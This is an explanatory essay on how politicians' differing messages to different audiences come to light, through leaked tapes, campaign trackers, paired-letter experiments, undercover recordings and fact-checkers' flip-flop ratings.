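Romney's remark about the 47% doesn't clearly pass the test. Prouty thought it was "diametrically opposed" to what Romney said in public, according to Hip-Hop Wired's *Florida Bartender, Scott Prouty, Comes Out As The Man Who Taped Romney’s*. But Romney was explaining which voters he could win, and a candidate can give up on winning people's votes while promising to govern for them. His less famous remarks about the Palestinians, on the same tape, come closer to passing. He told the donors that the Palestinians didn't want peace and that he saw no way to achieve it, then told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in July that he believed in a two-state solution. His best defence is the same as Netanyahu's, that he wanted two states but saw no chance of them.

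| Case | How it got out | What it revealed | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyurcsány, 2006 | Leaked recording | He had lied to voters | Yes |
| Obama's adviser on NAFTA, 2008 | Leaked memo | Campaign language was positioning | Disputed |
| Obama in San Francisco, 2008 | Guest's recording | Low opinion of some voters | No |
| Obama and Medvedev, 2012 | Open microphone | More room after the election | No |
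| Romney, 2012 | Worker's recording | Low opinion of some voters, doubts about peace | Disputed |
| Cruz, 2015 | Leaked recording | Same-sex marriage a lower priority | Disputed |
| Clinton's fundraiser, 2016 | Hacked email | Doubts about a rival's supporters | No |
| Clinton's 2013 speech, leaked 2016 | Hacked email | Approval of having two positions | No |
| Biden, 2024 | Open microphone | Impatience with an ally | No |
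| Trump, 2024 | Leaked recordings | Harsher versions of public lines | No |
| Paxton, 2026 | Guest's recording | Gloom about the campaign | Disputed |
| Albanese, 2026 | Open microphone | A crude joke | No |

Of the 12 cases, 1 clearly passes, or about 8%. If every disputed case were counted against the speaker, the share would be 5 in 12, or 42%. These are well-known leaks, not a random sample, so neither figure is good evidence about politicians in general. Strikingly little of the outrage over these leaks was about contradiction. Most of them embarrassed the speaker by revealing contempt, or doubts that his own side would rather not hear.

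### When speeches for supporters reach everyone else

Campaigns face a milder version of a leak every day, when a newspaper reports a speech meant for loyal supporters and undecided voters read it. García-Jimeno and Yildirim (2024), in *Persuasion and Dissuasion in Political Campaigns*, tried to measure how much this hurts campaigns. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2017 as *Matching Pennies on the Campaign Trail*, although Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Yildirim teaches, presents the study as new.

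In one model, a campaign is a guessing game between candidates and the press. A candidate can appeal to core supporters or to swing voters. Appealing to core supporters raises their turnout but puts off swing voters if the press reports it, while appealing to swing voters helps only if the press reports it. Newspapers prefer partisan remarks because they find cautious ones dull. If either side became predictable, the other would exploit it, so both have to vary what they do.

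The frequency of partisan remarks follows from the newspaper's calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the candidate makes a partisan remark, *η* the chance that a newspaper following her manages to publish a report, *π* the value of that report and *k* the cost of following her. The newspaper is indifferent between following her and staying at home when

*q* × *η* × *π* = *k*, or *q* = *k* / (*η* × *π*).

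In an example with invented numbers, following a candidate costs the press 1, and a report succeeds half the time and is worth 4. The candidate then makes partisan remarks 50% of the time. If the value of a report rises to 5, she makes them only 40% of the time. Candidates therefore become more careful as their partisan remarks become more valuable to the press.

García-Jimeno and Yildirim applied the model to 415 Senate races between 1980 and 2012, using 210,848 newspaper articles and 4,076 polls. To isolate the effect of press coverage, they used major sports events, which draw the press away from politics for reasons unrelated to the candidates. They estimated that Democrats aimed at their core supporters 56% of the time and Republicans 45%. When candidates raised that share by a tenth for a month (from 56% to about 62% for a Democrat), Democrats gained 3.3 points from higher turnout and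 Republicans gained 0.8. Swing voters also punished Democrats more than Republicans when the press reported remarks aimed at core supporters.

The difference between the parties is less certain than it appears from those figures. The Republican turnout effect is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be zero. García-Jimeno and Yildirim calculated the punishment by swing voters indirectly from their other estimates, assuming that candidates and newspapers were playing the game described in the model.

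The study also can't show whether a candidate contradicted herself, because it infers a remark's intended audience from the phrases in the article, without data on who was in the room or what she told others. A candidate who honestly changed emphasis between audiences would look the same in this data. García-Jimeno and Yildirim cite Romney's 47% remark as an example of the trade-off, but it fits their model badly. In the model, exposure drives away swing voters, while core supporters always stay loyal. In Sides and Vavreck's data, many of the people who wavered were Republicans.

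### Phone bans, and who leaks anyway

Campaigns have responded by trying to prevent recording. In 2012 Obama's staff regularly collected guests' phones before private events, while Romney's let donors keep their phones but put up signs asking them not to record, according to Pavement Pieces. By 2019 Trump's campaign was having guests at donor events keep their phones in locked pouches. Political Wire's *How the Trump Campaign Plans to Stop Leaks* (2019) quotes a Politico report that even donors who had given millions had to comply.

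In the earlier illustration, a ban that cut the chance of someone recording a private dinner from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 would lower the chance of detection from 4.5% to 0.9%. But a ban on guests' phones would not have stopped Prouty, who was working behind the bar. Nobody had told the staff to leave their cameras at home, according to *Mitt Romney’s damning ‘47 Percent’ video and the new politics of privacy*. The recordings from Trump's 2024 fundraisers suggest either that his campaign no longer used the pouches at every event or that someone got round them.

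Closing an event to the press can fail in similar ways. On 25 April 2026, White House reporters had to wait outside while Trump spoke to a cryptocurrency conference at his Florida club, Mar-a-Lago. One of them found a private livestream of the event and shared the link, and the stream soon went offline, according to Mediaite's *Trump Staffer Shuts Down Outlaw Livestream Inside Mar-a-lago* (2026). A candidate can also assume that someone is recording and give donors the same speech they give in public. Then there is nothing to leak, and outsiders cannot tell this apart from a ban that worked.

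Leaked remarks are a biased sample because someone has to want them made public. The person who recorded Paxton opposed him, and Prouty was angry about a factory. People who like what they hear at a dinner rarely pass it to a newspaper, even if it contradicts what the candidate tells everyone else. A donor who welcomes a private promise to end the crop subsidy, for example, has good reason to keep quiet. Leaks therefore probably include too many insults and gloomy remarks and too few of the private promises that would pass the test.

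The number of stories is also a poor guide to the number of events. Paxton's one lunch led to separate stories in the New York Times, Politico, Axios, CNN and Rolling Stone within about three weeks, because the clips came out one at a time. His campaign complained of "cherry-picked audio", according to OK!'s *Ken Paxton Talks Gov. Greg Abbott's 'Struggling' Campaign in Bombshell Leaked Audio* (2026). The complaint has some merit because the public heard only what the guest and the editors chose, whereas a nearly complete tape of Romney's remarks was available.

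Hacking adds its own bias because hackers choose which side to expose. In 2016 they published a huge number of Democrats' emails but nothing comparable from the Republicans, so voters could check Clinton's closed-door speeches against her public ones but had no such archive for Trump.

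## Campaign trackers and opposition research, from 2006

Scott Prouty recorded Mitt Romney only because he happened to be working at the dinner. Rival campaigns are more systematic and send trackers to follow an opposing candidate from event to event and record everything he says. Most trackers are paid, but the one who made the practice famous was a volunteer.

In August 2006, S. R. Sidarth, a 20-year-old student, spent a week filming George Allen, a Republican senator from Virginia, for Allen's Democratic opponent, Jim Webb. On Monday, Sidarth told Allen he was following him around. That Friday, Allen pointed him out at a rally as "Macaca or whatever his name is" and welcomed him to "America and the real world of Virginia", according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *“Humiliated and Appalled,” Virginia Student Calls for Apology From Sen. Allen* (2006). Sidarth, the son of Indian parents,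 had lived in Virginia all his life. Macaca is a genus of monkeys, and in parts of Europe the word is a slur against African immigrants. Allen apologised and said he hadn't known what it meant.

Webb's campaign posted the clip on YouTube, which was then 18 months old, and one copy drew more than 320,000 plays, according to Time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicos beware* said that week that the clip could ruin Allen's hopes of becoming president but probably wouldn't cost him his Senate seat. He lost by less than half a percentage point. The video may well have made the difference, but many other things could have too in a race that close.

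*Filing away a candidate's every word, trackers can upend political races* (Malloy, 2014) dates the first tracking cameras in Georgia to 1990, when a campaign had to hire a whole crew. By 2006, one volunteer with a camcorder could reach a national audience through a free website. A Minnesota tracker told MPR News that his job had puzzled people until they heard about Allen (*Candidates have few secrets from campaign 'trackers'*, 2006). By 2012, according to International Business Times' *Tracking Politicians*, trackers were widespread, and some candidates sent them to track rivals in their own party.

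But the video that made tracking standard showed Allen insulting someone in public, to a camera he knew belonged to his opponent. He didn't contradict anything he had told anyone else.

### From the event to the database

Two organisations turned tracking into an industry. David Brock, a conservative journalist turned liberal activist, founded American Bridge 21st Century in November 2010, according to FactCheck.org's profile *American Bridge 21st Century/AB PAC* (2022). It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Republicans had nothing like it in 2012, so former aides to Romney and the Republican National Committee founded America Rising in 2013. America Rising includes a company that can sell footage directly to campaigns, whereas American Bridge has to post a clip publicly before a campaign can use it.

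In 2012, American Bridge's 20 trackers recorded 3,000 events. By September 2014 it had 43 trackers, and they had already covered more than 9,000 events that year, according to National Journal figures cited in The Dish's *In The Gaffe Business* (2014). America Rising was smaller, with 11 full-time and 23 part-time trackers working in 20 states in February 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With election on horizon, each party is tracking the opposition* (2014). The Week's *Inside the dark and dirty world of oppo research* reported that by that autumn American Bridge had footage that would have taken a year to watch.

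A tracking group first chooses which races to cover. MinnPost (2018) reported that American Bridge was active in 75 races that year, with more than 40 trackers. The tracker then has to find the candidate's events, including poorly advertised ones in small towns, and get in. Michael Brodkorb, who ran tracking for Minnesota's Republicans, always wanted video from both Mankato and Minneapolis because candidates tended to take slightly different positions in the two cities. Most trackers stand at the back and say nothing, though a few shout questions, hoping for a bad reaction.

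For *Citizens United and the rise of the campaign tracker* (2012), Ryssdal watched an American Bridge tracker send his video and report to Washington from the front seat of his car. Sending them took less than an hour. According to HuffPost's *American Bridge Super PAC Uses Unique Research, Tracking Strategy*, the nightly reports cover what the candidate said, who introduced him and where he departed from his usual speech. Staff transcribe the remarks into a database, where a researcher can look up everything a candidate has said about a topic such as Social Security. The researcher checks new remarks against a "research book" on the candidate's past votes and statements, which can run to 500 pages.

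In 2012, when George Allen ran for his old Senate seat, a tracker recorded him telling a soldier's father that the country should never send troops into battle unprepared. A researcher read the tracker's report and quickly found that Allen, as a senator, had voted against bills that increased funding for body armour. The conflict between his statement and his votes several years earlier is fairly weak, because a senator can oppose a large spending bill for reasons unrelated to armour.

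Finally, the organisation decides whether to publish a clip or keep it. In August 2012, American Bridge was monitoring local television when Todd Akin, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Missouri, claimed that women's bodies could prevent pregnancy after "a legitimate rape". The group posted the clip on YouTube within hours. It had been collecting other damaging remarks by Akin for months, but released the full file only after he refused to withdraw from the race.

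### What trackers catch

American Bridge told Malloy that it was less concerned with embarrassing remarks than with whether candidates changed their positions or presented themselves differently to different constituencies. America Rising's director, Tim Miller, said much the same. According to International Business Times, both groups believed a politician could no longer say one thing at the senior centre and another at the chamber of commerce.

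Their best-known successes don't fit that description. American Bridge had its first in August 2011, when it recorded Jon Bruning, Nebraska's attorney general and the favourite for a Senate seat. He said raccoons were stealing beetles from a bucket because it was easier than hunting, "just like welfare recipients all across America". Like Allen, Bruning had insulted people rather than contradicted himself. He lost the Republican primary, though for several reasons, and the candidate who beat him won the seat. A former tracker in New Hampshire said that most of what he recorded was "policy stuff", so the famous clips aren't typical of what the archives contain.

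Chris Christie came closer to telling two audiences different things. In June 2014, the Supreme Court ruled that some private companies didn't have to cover contraception for their employees. Reporters in New Jersey, where Christie was governor, repeatedly asked whether he agreed, and he avoided the question. A month later, he told voters in conservative Iowa that he supported the ruling. This didn't contradict anything he had said in New Jersey, but people there learned his view only because American Bridge recorded him in Iowa.

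Trackers are well placed to catch contradictions between public events. If a candidate promises in one town to keep the crop subsidy and in another to end it, an organisation that films both events has both promises on video and staff whose job is to compare them. Trackers are much less help with private promises, because most donor dinners go unrecorded.

The pandemic let trackers into some events they would normally have struggled to enter. When campaigns moved online in spring 2020, trackers joined video calls meant for supporters, some under invented names, according to Morning Consult's *COVID-19 Made It Harder to Campaign, but It's Been a Boon*. Campaign staff searched the sign-up lists for suspicious accounts and Washington phone numbers. American Bridge said it had covered more than 1,600 events since the pandemic began, partly because one tracker could attend meetings far apart without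 driving. It also claimed to have produced hundreds of thousands of hours of footage, which can't be right because it would mean more than 100 hours per event.

### An archive the public can search

For most of this time, only American Bridge and its allies could search what it had collected. On 27 January 2026, American Bridge 21st Century (2026) opened part of its research to everyone as Research Books, which it said initially covered 37 Republican candidates. An AI tool called Research Agent searches the files and writes a summary with links to the original sources. Users can also connect their own chatbots to the research or download it as Word documents.

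This makes it much easier to compare two statements. A local reporter with an hour to spare can now search material that once required a team of researchers. But the full archive of tracking footage, which goes back 15 years and has automated transcripts, is still reserved for partners who work with the Democratic side, according to American Bridge 21st Century's *Become An American Bridge Partner*. The public mostly gets what researchers chose to hurt the candidates, and an AI summary of one-sided files will be one-sided even if every link works. MEMRI's translations have the same problem. The details also need checking, because the announcement promised "fast, precise, fact-driven weapons" but put two of its Senate candidates in the wrong states.

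### Why a rival pays for this

A tracker who covered more than 200 events in 15 months wrote in Marketplace (2012) that revealing moments were "few and far between". Few newspapers would pay a reporter to sit through so many speeches for so few of these moments. Mike Gehrke, a former research director for the Democrats, said in Campaigns & Elections' *When Does Tracking Go Too Far?* that tracking used to be the only way to get footage of events that news outlets weren't covering.

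Tracking is a modest expense for a political organisation, and rivals pay for it because a single clip can decide a Senate race. A job posting for a tracker in Arizona offered about $47,000 a year, according to Arizona Agenda. At that salary, American Bridge's 43 trackers in 2014 would have cost about $2 million, or roughly $225 for each of 9,000 events, not counting travel and headquarters staff.

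The same motive affects what the public sees, because a rival gains from the most damaging version of a remark, whether or not it is the fairest. In 2014, American Bridge sent out its tracker's video of David Perdue, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, under a headline about him signing "a Young Woman's Torso". BuzzFeed ran the story and then retracted it. The woman had diabetes and had asked Perdue to sign her insulin pump to raise awareness of the disease. The event was real, but American Bridge's description of it was misleading.

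Rivals also lose interest in candidates who can't win. In 2002, Brodkorb stopped tracking Tim Penny, a third-party candidate for governor of Minnesota, because Penny no longer seemed worth the expense. Penny's staff had hated the trackers, but took their disappearance as a sign that he was going to lose. According to the conservative site InfluenceWatch, American Bridge follows some state and local politicians who might seek higher office, under a programme called Rising Stars. But it chooses them for the threat they may pose later, rather than for how likely they are to mislead voters.

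The usual defence of partisan tracking is that each side watches the other, so voters hear the worst about both. This works best when the two sides have similar resources. In 2014 their budgets were fairly close, at $18 million for American Bridge and about $10 million for America Rising. In 2012, before America Rising existed, American Bridge had no Republican equivalent.

In 2022, American Bridge received $32.0 million, according to Ballotpedia's *American Bridge 21st Century*, while America Rising's PAC received about $576,000, according to Ballotpedia's *America Rising*. This more than 50-fold gap overstates the difference in tracking, because American Bridge spends much of its money on other things and America Rising's company doesn't have to publish its finances. The Republican PAC filed to close in 2023, but the company was still active in August 2025, so Republicans may still do plenty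 of tracking, though outsiders can no longer see how much.

The defence is weakest in safe seats, where the opposing party has little reason to pay for a tracker. A contested primary can partly make up for this. In October 2015, for example, a super PAC supporting Jeb Bush sent a tracker to film Marco Rubio, another Republican running for president. But if a popular incumbent has no serious challenger in either party, there may be nobody with a reason to compare her speeches.

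### Consent laws and closed doors

Federal law lets a person record a conversation they are part of without telling the others. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Washington, require everyone's consent, but their laws generally protect only conversations that people can reasonably expect to be private, which a speech at a public rally is not. Consent laws therefore restrict someone hiding a recorder at a private dinner much more than a tracker openly filming a rally.

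Hosts are a bigger obstacle for trackers, because they can refuse entry to a private event. In 2011, Rob McKenna, a Republican running for governor of Washington, asked a Democratic tracker at a small meeting of Young Republicans to turn off his camera. The tracker refused and the hosts called 911, according to WUSF's *When Politicians Slip, Video Trackers Are There* (2012). The video went on YouTube with a title calling McKenna "Camera Shy". Many hosts now avoid such scenes by declaring events closed to the press in advance, but the candidate may then get less news coverage.

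Throwing trackers out doesn't always work either. When Rubio's staff threw out the pro-Bush tracker, they didn't notice one from American Bridge, who recorded the speech, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential campaign trackers and opposition researchers, 2016*.

### More consistent or just more guarded?

Tracking might make politicians keep to one position, or it might only make them say less. The people who spoke to reporters about it mostly described the second effect, though none had measured it. The research director for Minnesota's Democrats told MinnPost that candidates had become "a lot more cautious". National Review (2016) described party committees training candidates to pretend to be on the phone when a tracker approached, and sometimes sending a friendly tracker for practice. A Republican state senator told NPR, in a report republished by WUSF, that irony was risky on camera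 because opponents would take it out of context.

Gina Countryman, a Minnesota Republican, claimed in MinnPost that tracking had made candidates more consistent: "you don't get to have multiple, different messages anymore". But in the same article she said that politicians still tailored their remarks and could be more open with people they were comfortable with. People who run tracking operations have an interest in saying that it keeps politicians honest, and candidates have an interest in saying that it stifles them.

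To separate the two effects, a researcher could code candidates' statements from before and after tracking began, much as Friedman and colleagues coded those of Israeli leaders, and count the questions the candidates avoided. If candidates contradicted themselves less but answered as many questions as before, tracking would probably have made them more consistent. If they contradicted themselves less because they stopped answering, as Christie did in New Jersey, voters would know less about the candidates' views.

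## Undercover supporters and paired letters, from 2007

A tester who poses as a farmer or a donor can ask a politician about a particular subject, while monitors, bartenders and trackers have to wait for the politician to bring it up. Political scientists have done this by post, with letters that take opposite sides of an issue, and activists have done it in person, posing as supporters and carrying hidden cameras.

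### Two letters to every senator

In 2007 the US Senate was debating a bill to overhaul the immigration system. *Explaining Explanations* (Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling, 2015) used the debate to test all 100 senators. Each senator received one letter in favour of reform and one against, both from constituents in the senator's home state. Every senator got the same two letters. The letter against complained of "illegal immigrants streaming across the border from Mexico", as quoted in *Online Supporting Information for How Responsive are Political Elites?*, the supplement to a later review of such experiments.

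*Neil Malhotra*, a Stanford article about the study (Chipman, 2015), dates the letters to early 2007. The bill died on 28 June, when the Senate refused to end debate on it (Congressional Record, 2007), so any reply that reported this vote must have been sent that summer or later.

*How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa 2017) reports that the senators' offices answered 73% of the letters, or about 146 of 200. The average across 41 similar experiments was 53%. A contradiction can appear only if an office answered both letters, and with 146 replies, between 46 and 73 offices must have done so. That is still a far higher share than in the earlier illustration, where only 9% of rallies and dinners left two records to compare.

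Grose and colleagues checked whether each office answered, whether it said how the senator had voted, and what else it brought up. They found that senators were as likely to answer constituents who disagreed with them as those who agreed, and as likely to tell them about the vote, but the rest of the letter differed. A senator who had voted to move the bill forward would tell an opponent of immigration about that vote, but was more likely to add that she had supported amendments for border security. A senator who had voted the other way would tell a supporter of immigration about his vote, then mention his efforts to reunite families or admit more skilled workers.

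Grose and colleagues call this compensating. When the senator and constituent agreed, the extra material reinforced the agreement. Most senators tailored their letters in one of these ways, though Chipman notes that some sent both constituents essentially the same letter.

This is mostly a shift in emphasis. A senator who votes for a bill and also for more border guards can truthfully mention either vote to any constituent. These senators still mentioned their vote on the bill, whereas Druckman's review stresses what representatives leave out when they write to people who disagree with them.

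Some of the tailoring may not have been strategic. The two letters expressed different concerns as well as opposing positions. The letter against reform was about the border, so a reply about border security was partly an answer to the letter. A cleaner test would have asked every senator the same question and changed only a line about who was writing.

Letters about votes are also unlikely to contain lies, because votes are public and a senator who misreported one in a signed letter would give her opponents proof. Her office might be less careful about a promise, such as what she will do about the crop subsidy next year, because nobody can look that up.

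### What readers took from the letters

The letters reported the senators' votes accurately but still misled people. In a second experiment, Grose and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public to read tailored or untailored letters from the senators. They apparently recruited these readers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which is among the keywords listed for their data. The readers said whether they agreed with the senator, whether they would vote for him and how they thought he had voted on the bill.

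Every letter stated the senator's vote, and nearly everyone who read an untailored letter identified that vote correctly. Tailoring cut accuracy nearly in half, to what Malhotra described to Chipman as a coin flip. Tailored letters also won senators more support, especially from readers who disagreed with the vote.

This is a warning for any method that relies on what an audience remembers. Suppose a reporter finds a farmer and a donor who each got a letter from the same senator, and each is sure that she is on his side. She may have told both of them plainly how she voted, so the reporter can't tell whether she contradicted herself without seeing the letters.

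### Asking a candidate in person

In June 2021, Glenn Youngkin, the Republican candidate for governor of Virginia, spoke to two people at a fundraiser, apparently one held with a Republican women's club on 17 June. One was Lauren Windsor, who runs a web show funded by a liberal advocacy group. She gave her name as Michelle, her middle name, and pretended to want a law like Texas's, which bans abortion once a fetal heartbeat can be detected. The other, a man calling himself Pete, asked whether Youngkin would "take it to the abortionists".

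Youngkin answered that "in this campaign, I can't", according to Flux's *Virginia GOP gubernatorial candidate says he has to hide true views* (2021). Once he was governor with a majority in the state House, he said, "we can start going on offense". But as a campaign topic, it "won't win my independent votes that I have to get". The American Independent, a website that American Bridge helps to fund, published the video on 7 July. A tracker at the back of a rally would have been very unlikely to record this, because a candidate has no reason to tell a crowd that he is avoiding a subject.

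Youngkin's Democratic opponent, Terry McAuliffe, accused him of hiding his true agenda, NBC Washington reported. Youngkin's campaign replied that the recording proved he "says the same thing no matter who he is talking to". *McAuliffe stretches Youngkin's opaque anti-abortion plans* (Fiske, 2021) compared the recording with what Youngkin said later. In June, Youngkin had called himself "staunchly, unabashedly pro-life" and opposed public funding of abortions, but took no position on the Texas law. In a debate on 16 September, he said he would not have signed that law. He favoured restricting abortion from the point when a fetus can feel pain, which some opponents of abortion put at 20 weeks. Neither side's description is quite right, because voters who watched the debate heard a more specific position than the activists had.

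Youngkin said he was keeping quiet about an issue to win votes. He didn't contradict himself, but his admission is more revealing than Clinton's general remark about public and private positions.

His "not yet" may instead have been an easy way to put off two insistent supporters without losing their votes. Jarvis, writing for the news site Virginia Scope, noted that they pushed him towards extreme statements, and that he outright agreed only to oppose taxpayer funding and to undo recent Democratic changes. If so, he meant to mislead opponents of abortion. We can't tell from the recording which audience he was being less honest with.

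Conservatives have used the same method against Democrats. In October 2018, Project Veritas released hidden-camera footage from the re-election campaign of Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator from Missouri. McCaskill said that electing more Democrats would help pass gun safety measures. Her staff said that the campaign kept quiet about how much gun control she would support, because she needed moderate voters. McCaskill replied that her views on guns were already public. As with the memo about Obama and NAFTA, the most damaging claims came from people who worked for the politician.

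### One conversation against 200 letters

Windsor's recording shows how Youngkin answered only one side of the abortion debate. Nobody is known to have asked him the same question at the same event as a supporter of abortion rights, so his answer can only be compared with his public statements. The letter experiment collected replies to both sides, and the researchers had fixed the wording of the letters beforehand. In a conversation, each person responds to what the other says, so it is hard to know what Youngkin would have said if the activists had pushed less.

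Letters also reach many more politicians. The 41 experiments Costa collected up to early 2016 ranged from 108 cases to 5,908. But few of them could have caught a contradiction, because in 34 the letter or email asked for practical help, such as how to claim unemployment benefits, and only 7 asked about policy. Many tested for discrimination, and Costa found that officials were almost 10 percentage points less likely to answer constituents from ethnic minorities.

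Anyone can repeat a letter experiment, at least until offices start to recognise the letters, but an undercover activist can seldom test the same candidate twice. Researchers now use the design of the letter experiments on AI models.

The undercover recording had far more effect on the public argument. WGBH's *Far from Texas, the Virginia governor's race will test how abortion motivates* (2021) reported that it had intensified Virginia's abortion debate, and McAuliffe spent much of September running an advertisement that exaggerated what Youngkin had said. Chipman's article and the researchers' own summary describe what most senators did without naming any of them, so a voter could not have learned from either what her own senators did.

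### Whether the lie is justified

Landgrave (2021), in *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, notes that these studies deceive officials about who is writing, what the writer is doing and why. They also make offices do unnecessary work. The senators' offices had little extra work. If each reply took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the 146 replies took 36.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per senator. The damage to trust could be more serious, because an office that learns some of its mail comes from researchers may start to doubt real constituents.

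In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato asked scholars and members of the public about two hypothetical experiments. Both groups reacted badly to deception and to the lack of consent. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be included in a typical field experiment without their consent.

But if researchers needed politicians' consent, politicians could prevent anyone from testing them. *Using Citizen Voice to Evaluate Experiments on Politicians* (2024), a British study, suggests consulting citizens instead, since they have an interest in holding their representatives to account. Crabtree and Dhima add in *Auditing ethics* that anyone weighing the harm of such a study should also ask how well other methods could answer the same question. Leaks and trackers are poor substitutes for these studies when politicians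 contradict themselves in private.

Landgrave tried a less deceptive design on state legislators' offices and still found discrimination against Hispanics. The discrimination shrank when the offices believed their behaviour would become public. Publicity may therefore help reduce discrimination, but it makes contradictions harder to measure, because an office that expects someone to compare its letters has a strong reason to make them match.

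Broockman and Butler avoided the problem in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* by working with state legislators, who sent their constituents letters with randomly assigned content. This shows how the letters affect voters, but not what the legislators would have written on their own.

Undercover recording is harder to defend, because it can damage a named person based on one conversation. Critics usually call it entrapment, since an activist can supply the extreme words herself and publish the politician's polite nod. Youngkin mostly didn't go along with the activists' wording, which makes what he did say better evidence. Releasing the whole conversation would at least let viewers judge how hard the activists had pushed.

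Press ethics codes set a stricter standard. The Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to avoid undercover methods unless open ones won't yield information vital to the public. Windsor's recording partly meets that standard, since Youngkin gave no direct answer in the September debate when asked whether he would sign a heartbeat bill with exceptions for rape, incest and danger to the mother's life. But the debate came three months after the recording, so it can't have been her reason for going undercover, and she didn't get an answer to that question on the recording either.

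## How fact-checkers judge contradictory statements, from 2007

Letters and hidden cameras can produce two statements to compare, but someone still has to judge whether they conflict. Fact-checkers have done some of this judging since 2007, when The Washington Post started its Fact Checker column and the St. Petersburg Times, a Florida newspaper, launched PolitiFact. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking* describes PolitiFact's history.

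Fact-checkers mostly look for false statements, which they identify by comparing a single statement with evidence about the world. To find an inconsistency, they compare two statements by the same speaker. Both might be false, or neither might be a factual claim. If a candidate tells farmers that she will keep the crop subsidy, no fact makes her promise true or false on the day she makes it, but a fact-checker can still compare it with what she told donors.

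### Two scales for a change of position

PolitiFact rates factual claims on its Truth-O-Meter, which runs from True down to Pants on Fire. In the site's first year, politicians accused each other of flip-flopping so often that the editors wanted a separate way to judge whether someone had really changed position. In 2008 they introduced the Flip-O-Meter, which has three ratings:

- No Flip means no substantial change. The reporter needs earlier and later statements or votes that agree.
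- Half Flip means a partial change or inconsistent statements. Usually the politician has kept some of the earlier position and dropped the rest.
- Full Flop means a major reversal. Barack Obama earned one for bombing Libya in 2011, which was the opposite of his position on such military action in 2007, according to Adair (2011), in *Flip-O-Meter bounces back to life*.

PolitiFact's published principles define a Half Flip only as a partial change in position. The definition does not mention "inconsistent statements," a phrase that could cover a candidate who told farmers and donors different things in the same week.

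The Washington Post's Fact Checker column gave misleading claims one to four Pinocchios. It also gave an upside-down Pinocchio for what Glenn Kessler's *The Fact Checker Rating System* defines as a "clear but unacknowledged" flip-flop from an earlier position. A politician who admitted changing her mind would therefore not receive one, whereas PolitiFact rates the change whether or not she admits it.

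In August 2017, Kessler's team gave an upside-down Pinocchio to a Donald Trump tweet about the stock market because he had earlier worried that the market was bloated. Lybrand (2017), in *The Washington Post Struggles With The Difference*, objected that the tweet wasn't incorrect and that the column claimed to be interested only in verifiable facts. The tweet wasn't false, as Lybrand said, but what Trump had said earlier was also a verifiable fact.

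### How Gavin Newsom got a Half Flip

On 14 May 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed cutting back Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for people on low incomes. Adults in the country illegally would no longer be able to enrol from 2026, and those already enrolled would pay $100 a month from 2027. Two days later, PolitiFact published its rating, *Newsom championed Medicaid for immigrants in California illegally* (Sherman, 2025).

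The fact-checkers first had to establish Newsom's earlier position. Within hours of taking office in 2019, he called for insuring immigrants in the country illegally, and California extended coverage to them in phases between 2020 and 2024. In December 2023 his office said that everyone deserved affordable coverage regardless of immigration status.

Sherman also asked Newsom's office to explain the proposal. A spokesman said there was "no position change", because the state would keep insuring these immigrants under new rules to control costs. The governor was more candid in his fact sheet, which said that he had championed the expansions and that Trump's tariffs had weakened the state's revenues.

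Newsom got a Half Flip because he had given up part of his position and kept part of it. A public health professor told Sherman that the premium would take roughly 7.5% of the income of someone at the federal poverty level. But children would keep full coverage, and adults could still enrol for emergency and pregnancy care.

PolitiFact didn't give Newsom a milder rating on account of rising costs, although California had just borrowed $3.4 billion to cover an overrun in the programme. It also gave him little credit for a plan he proposed in 2006 as mayor of San Francisco, which already included monthly premiums. Given that plan, the new premium looks like less of a change in his position than the freeze on enrolment does. On the Post's scale, he might have avoided a bad rating altogether because of the fact sheet.

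### Who was listening

Newsom announced his cuts at a public press conference, so the Half Flip doesn't mean he told two audiences different things. Adair and Jacobson (2012) write in *PolitiFact's guide to Mitt Romney's flip-flops* that the Flip-O-Meter is meant to examine public statements and proposals "over time", and the upside-down Pinocchio also requires an earlier position. Neither scale takes account of the audience, even when the audience seems to explain the change.

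In March 2015, Wisconsin's governor, Scott Walker, who was preparing to run for president, told a farm conference in Iowa that he was willing to continue the federal requirement to blend ethanol, often made from corn, into petrol. He added that he hoped the country could eventually do without it. In 2006 he had opposed ethanol mandates "whether they are from Washington or Madison". PolitiFact rated the change a Half Flip (Nelson 2015, *Has Scott Walker changed his view on ethanol mandates?*). A later PolitiFact article noted how much the mandate mattered to Iowa's farmers, but PolitiFact based the rating on the difference between his 2006 and 2015 positions.

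Three days after the rating, Walker spoke by phone to supporters of the Tea Party Patriots, a conservative group. Hot Air's *Walker* (2015) reports that the first question was why he had changed his position on ethanol. He replied that he had been consistent, and that in Iowa he had said "I think we need to phase it out". But PJ Media's *Scott Walker Swears He Didn't Flip-Flop on Ethanol Mandates* (2015) reports that he also told them he accepted the federal mandate for now. Walker had changed his position since 2006, but he described roughly the same policy to the farmers and the activists, with more emphasis on ending the mandate when he spoke to the activists, who disliked it.

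PolitiFact has also checked accusations about what politicians told particular audiences. In February 2016, Ted Cruz said that Marco Rubio, his rival for the Republican nomination, had promised on the Spanish-language channel Univision not to rescind DACA on his first day as president. DACA was Obama's programme of temporary legal status for some people brought to the country illegally as children. Sherman (2016), in *Did Marco Rubio say in Spanish on Univision that he would not*, rated Cruz's accusation Half True on the Truth-O-Meter. Rubio had said in April 2015 that he wouldn't end the programme immediately, but Cruz left out that Rubio had also said it would have to end.

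A reader who sees "Half True" learns that Cruz was partly right about the interview, but not whether Rubio told English speakers something else. Sherman's evidence suggests that he didn't. Two months before the interview, Rubio had told reporters that the programme must eventually end but that he didn't advocate cancelling it right away. In February 2016 his spokesman said it would start to end on the first day, with no new applicants and no renewals. That sounds tougher, though people with permits could presumably have kept them until they expired. Translation also caused confusion. The first English version on the website Breitbart had Rubio calling the programme "important", but the word was missing from the passage of Univision's official transcript that Breitbart published the next day.

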